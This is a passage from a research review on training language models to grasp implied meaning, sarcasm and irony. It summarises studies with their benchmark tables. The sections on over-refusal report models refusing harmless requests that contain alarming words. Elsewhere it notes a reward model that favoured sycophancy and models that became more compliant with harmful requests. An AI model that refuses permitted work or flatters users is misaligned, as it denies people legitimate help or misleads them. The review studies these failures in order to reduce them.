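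The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to an exercise, and each earns up to 1 point for its format and 2 points if the judge accepts it. If $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, the training signal is:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose all eight answers have the right format but the judge accepts only two. Those two earn 3 points each and the other six earn 1 each. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so the signal is +1.73 for the accepted answers and −0.58 for the rest. Training makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If all eight answers were right, every signal would be zero, so Park and colleagues drop such exercises beforehand.

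### How much does the comparison add?

Park and colleagues also trained models with a script that left out the comparison with other remarks. The results after both stages of training were:

| Model and test | Before | Without the comparison | PragReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, PragMega | 73.4% | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, PragMega | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, yes-or-no test | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% |
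| Qwen3-14B, metonymy | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, AltPrag (out of 10) | 7.78 | 8.07 | 8.14 |

The metonymy test requires identifying what an expression stands for, such as "blue jacket" for a sailor. On the three tests scored in percentages, the larger model ended up within one percentage point of the human averages. By contrast, the earlier preference-tuning method that Park and colleagues reran for comparison didn't improve the same models overall.

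The evidence for the total gain is stronger than the evidence for the comparison's share of it. Three separate training runs of the larger model averaged 86.0 per cent on PragMega, and two models from other developers improved by 6.5 and 9.5 points. But on a test of 169 questions, the comparison added only five correct answers for the smaller model and two for the larger one. The metonymy result is the best evidence that the comparison helps. The script without the comparison was a strong baseline, because it also included instructions to look beyond the literal meaning and listed irony and sarcasm among the things to watch for.

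Park and colleagues found some direct evidence that training reduced literal readings. They had GPT-4.1-mini sort the models' PragMega errors into types, and its labels agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with one another's. After training, errors from reading the wording literally fell from 30 to 15, and errors about the speaker's purpose fell from 40 to 22. Errors in which the model inferred something the scenario didn't support did not fall.

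PragMega includes irony, but Park and colleagues don't report a separate score for it, so they show a gain only for implied meaning in general. Irony may benefit less from the comparison. A user whose file opened would say exactly "Great, thanks, very helpful", so asking what a satisfied user would have said favours the literal reading. Basic RSA fails on irony for a similar reason. To recognise the complaint, the model has to notice from context that the file is still broken, which it can't learn by comparing alternative wordings.

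The method also barely improved models' understanding of uncooperative speakers. In a test on courtroom questioning, models judged whether a witness's answer damaged the witness's own side. The correlation between the larger model's judgements and people's rose only from 0.047 to 0.062, a change much smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

### What follows from training without human labels

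Park and colleagues used no human labels of what speakers meant, although people wrote the criteria for a good exercise and checked the examples in the prompts. The gain must therefore come largely from abilities the model already had but didn't reliably use. This means a developer can reduce some literal readings without feedback from raters.

This doesn't show that human labels lack information about implied meaning, or that they are unnecessary. To compare people's marks with the model's own, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on each, using the same answers. PragReST can't correct a misunderstanding that affects both the exercises the model writes and the marks it gives. In the Hindi test described earlier, several models took a standard polite refusal to mean that the speaker planned to come. A model that makes this mistake could write the wrong answer into an exercise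 and then reward itself for repeating it.

The judge's marks were also imperfect. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 answers, and the judge agreed with their verdict on 80 (Cohen's kappa is about 0.6). The published rates imply that the judge accepted 50 answers, 11 of which the researchers rejected. Some of those 11 may have been unclear rather than wrong, because the researchers counted an answer as incorrect if either of them had skipped it. Training on these marks still improved the models.

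### Adding reasons to people's labels

Another method starts from human labels and adds the reasoning behind them. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) used existing collections of indirect answers that people had labelled as meaning yes or no. In their example, somebody asks John whether he can make a cake, and he replies, "Can birds fly?", which is labelled "yes". GPT-4o-mini then received the label and explained it, in this case by saying that John answered with a question whose answer is obviously yes.

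The researchers fine-tuned three small models twice, once on labels alone and once on explanations followed by labels. They did the same with DPO. For the rejected answers that DPO needs, they combined the wrong label with a faulty explanation from one of 50 templates written by a linguist. The average F-scores on three sets of questions were:

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on labels | Fine-tuned with explanations | DPO on labels | DPO with explanations |
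|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.5 | 44.8 | 82.3 | 67.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70.9 | 71.4 | 78.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.6 | 82.2 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 84.2 |

Sravanthi and colleagues report that explanations raised scores by about 11 points on average. More than half of that gain comes from the fine-tuned Llama model, which had scored lower after training on labels alone than it did with no training. Across the other five comparisons, the average gain is about 6 points, and in one of them explanations lowered the score. Explanations helped most consistently in ordinary fine-tuning.

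In another experiment, the researchers replaced correct explanations with faulty ones. The fine-tuned model's F-scores fell as low as 2 per cent, so the content of the explanations mattered, not just their length.

This resembles the problem with preference labels more than PragReST does. A preference label records that a rater chose the apology over "You're welcome!" but not that she noticed the sarcasm. If reasons help a model learn from yes-or-no labels, they might also help it learn from preferences. But GPT-4o-mini wrote these reasons after seeing the answer, and nobody compared them with reasons from the people who chose the labels.

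The gain was shown mainly on indirect answers, and more than half of the test questions had answers generated by GPT-4o-mini. Sravanthi and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors involved language that needs an extra step of interpretation, such as sarcasm, metaphor or exaggeration. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this method, its score on the yes-or-no test rose from 80.3 to 82.8 per cent, but the training data included an expanded version of that test. Its score on PragMega fell from 73.4 to 69.8 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The method therefore hasn't been shown to help beyond the kinds of question in the training data, at least for Qwen3.

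### Putting Grice in the prompt

In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) changed only the prompt, not the model. They began the prompt with a summary of Grice's theory or of relevance theory and told the model to reason using that theory. The Grice summary lists the maxims and explains that an apparent breach signals that the speaker means something else. They compared this with asking only for an answer and with asking the model to think step by step.

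The test had 520 PragMega questions, including 125 about irony. In one, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The options include that he enjoys listening to them and that he doesn't want to hear their arguments. On irony, the models were right this often:

| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Grice summary | Relevance summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
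| GPT-4o | 69% | 86% | 92% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 66% | 73% | 71% |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 67% | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64% | 56% | 72% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 51% | 70% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 44% | 55% | 51% |

Prompts containing a summary of Grice's theory outperformed both ordinary prompts in all six models, by between 6 and 19 points. GPT-4o's gain was the smallest and could be chance on its own, but gains in all six models are hard to explain by chance. Over all 520 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 87.7 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and 94.0 per cent with the Grice summary.

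Sato and colleagues also tested whether any impressive-sounding theory would work as well as Grice's. Telling GPT-4o to reason by X-bar theory, a theory of sentence structure, lowered its overall accuracy to 81.2 per cent. They also invented a theory in which meaning depends on the physical distance between speaker and listener. Describing this theory to the model gave 86.9 per cent, slightly below step-by-step reasoning. But naming it without a description gave 90.0 per cent, about the same as naming Grice's theory alone (90.2). So the content of the summary matters, but some of the benefit may come from any hint that the question is about interpretation.

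Every irony question in the test contains an ironic remark, so a prompt that makes a model more suspicious can only help its irony score. The study doesn't measure how often the same prompt would make a model mistake sincere thanks for sarcasm. In the (RSA)² experiments, allowing for irony improved a model's reading of ironic remarks but made it worse at reading sincere ones, and the same could happen here.

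The prompt seems to make some models worse at questions about polite or self-serving lies. In one example, a boy who has been watching television tells his mother he was reading. He wants her to believe him, so he isn't cooperating in Grice's sense. Compared with asking only for an answer, the Grice summary lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on these questions from 77 to 66 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B's from 82 to 72 per cent. GPT-4o's score stayed at 97 per cent.

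All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may not need this help. The result still matters for training because PragReST shows how to make a prompt's effect permanent. A developer could generate answers with the Grice summary in the prompt, keep those that match what writers said they meant, and train on them with the summary removed.

### Separating harmful requests from alarming ones

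Over-refusal is a different kind of literal reading, in which a model reacts to an alarming word rather than to the request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares a harmless question about how to "eliminate jobs" at the user's company with a harmful one about "terminating people I don't like". When the researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests, the models refused more requests of both kinds.

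They explain this by how training on one request affects the answer to another. If a model learns to refuse a harmful request $x$, the change in its tendency to refuse a different request $x'$ is roughly:

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Here $K$ measures how similarly training on the two requests would adjust the model's parameters. It was high between harmful requests and alarming but harmless ones, and ordinary safety training hardly changed it. What the model learned about one group therefore carried over to the other.

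Their remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before safety training. The developer takes 250 harmless requests with alarming words and 500 harmful ones, and adjusts the model so that its internal representations are similar within each group and different between the groups. Pairs that the model finds harder to separate get a stronger push. Ordinary safety training follows. The table compares models with and without the extra stage, using 1,319 alarming but harmless prompts from a benchmark called OR-Bench and 938 harmful prompts:

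| Model | Harmless prompts refused, without | With | Harmful prompts handled safely, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 17% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 29% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 15% | 93% | 91% |

An extra training stage that used harmless requests sharply reduced over-refusal, and the two larger models' safety scores fell by only 1 or 2 points. Adding the same requests to ordinary safety training worked less well, leaving the larger Qwen model with a refusal rate of 47 per cent. The extra stage also lowered general quality, as a model judge chose the two larger models' answers over those of models without it only about 46 per cent of the time.

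Lu and colleagues took harmless requests from XSTest and harmful ones from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. The requests weren't paired by wording, so a model could partly separate them by style. Xue and colleagues countered refusal triggers with harmless rewrites of harmful requests, which come closer to matched pairs because they keep much of the original wording.

For sarcasm, a matched pair would contain the same thank-you message, sent once after the user receives a working file and once after the user receives a broken one. Contrastive refinement could then train the model to distinguish the two conversations before preference training. However, the method has been tested only on alarming words, and someone would first have to determine which thank-you messages were sarcastic.

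### Exploring the harmful reading first

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, observe that a model's written reasoning often just confirms a refusal it was going to give anyway. They train a model to explore how a request could be harmful before it settles on an answer. On harmful requests, they reward the reasoning for containing harmful material, up to a limit, and the final answer for being safe. On harmless requests, they reward the model for being helpful.

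The two rewards compete, and adding them together failed. The reasoning became increasingly harmful, even on harmless requests, and the answers to those requests became less helpful. Kim and Kumar solved this by applying one reward only to the reasoning and the other only to the answer.

They summarise the result in one score, the quadratic mean of the share of attacks the model resisted ($s$) and the share of alarming but harmless prompts it didn't refuse ($c$):

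$$Q = \sqrt{\frac{s^2 + c^2}{2}}$$

SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930, against 0.892 for a model rewarded only for its final answer. The score combines resistance to attacks with compliance with harmless prompts, so it can't show how much of the gain came from fewer refusals. A model that managed 93 per cent on both would score 0.93, but so would one that resisted 99 per cent of attacks and complied with only about 87 per cent of harmless prompts.

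In a separate test, Kim and Kumar replaced the start of SEAR-1.5B's reasoning with harmful text and found that the model hadn't become easier to corrupt. Its answers to two sets of harmful requests scored 0.901 and 0.815 for safety, against 0.869 and 0.769 for the comparison model.

All of this evidence concerns harmful or alarming requests. Considering a second reading before answering would also help with sarcasm, but the reward here favours only the harmful reading. A similar reward for finding sarcasm could make a model read sarcasm into every polite message. To prevent this, training would have to include plenty of sincere messages and penalise unnecessary apologies.

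### Scoring named criteria

An ordinary reward model produces one number, so a developer can't see whether an answer scored well because it was cheerful or because it addressed the user's complaint. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) replace that number with a sum of scores on named criteria:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\, s_j(x,y)$$

Here $s_j$ is the score a model judge gives answer $y$ on criterion $j$, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. They set the initial weights by having a model rank answers according to the constitution, then changed selected weights by hand and fine-tuned models on the answers with the highest totals.

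Named criteria can expose a bad incentive. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. After the researchers changed that weight to a penalty, the trained model's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it.

Under its constitution, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, so a criterion such as "responds to what the user meant" would fit. Suppose the cheerful reply to the sarcastic thanks scores 1 for friendliness and 0 for meaning, while the apology scores 0 for friendliness and 1 for meaning. If friendliness has a weight of 0.5 and meaning has a weight of 0.3, the cheerful reply scores 0.2 higher overall. Raising the weight on meaning to 1 puts the apology ahead by 0.5. A developer could make that correction without collecting new preferences.

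But the correction works only if the judge recognises the sarcasm. If the judge takes the thanks literally, it will give the cheerful reply the point for meaning, and raising the weight on meaning will increase that reply's lead. A criterion specifies what to look for but can't supply a fact the judge lacks, such as whether the file opened.

A fixed list of criteria also limits what a reward can learn from people. Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to the preference labels for a job recommendation task. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the trained models, while rewards built from criteria passed on very little, because no criterion could express which gender should benefit. The limit was useful in this case, but it could do harm with irony. If raters noticed sarcasm that no criterion covered, the reward would have trouble learning from their choices.

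Changing reward weights doesn't necessarily make a model better at telling cases apart. When the researchers increased the reward for helpfulness, their models became more helpful but also complied more with harmful requests. Their experiments covered this trade-off, political lean, sycophancy and gender bias, but not irony or other implied meaning.

An existing method for scoring sycophancy could be adapted to sarcasm. In that method, a judge compares the model's answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the substance has changed. For sarcastic thanks, the judge could compare the model's replies when the file worked and when it was broken. If the developer knows which file was broken, the judge could detect that a model ignores the difference without having to recognise the sarcasm.
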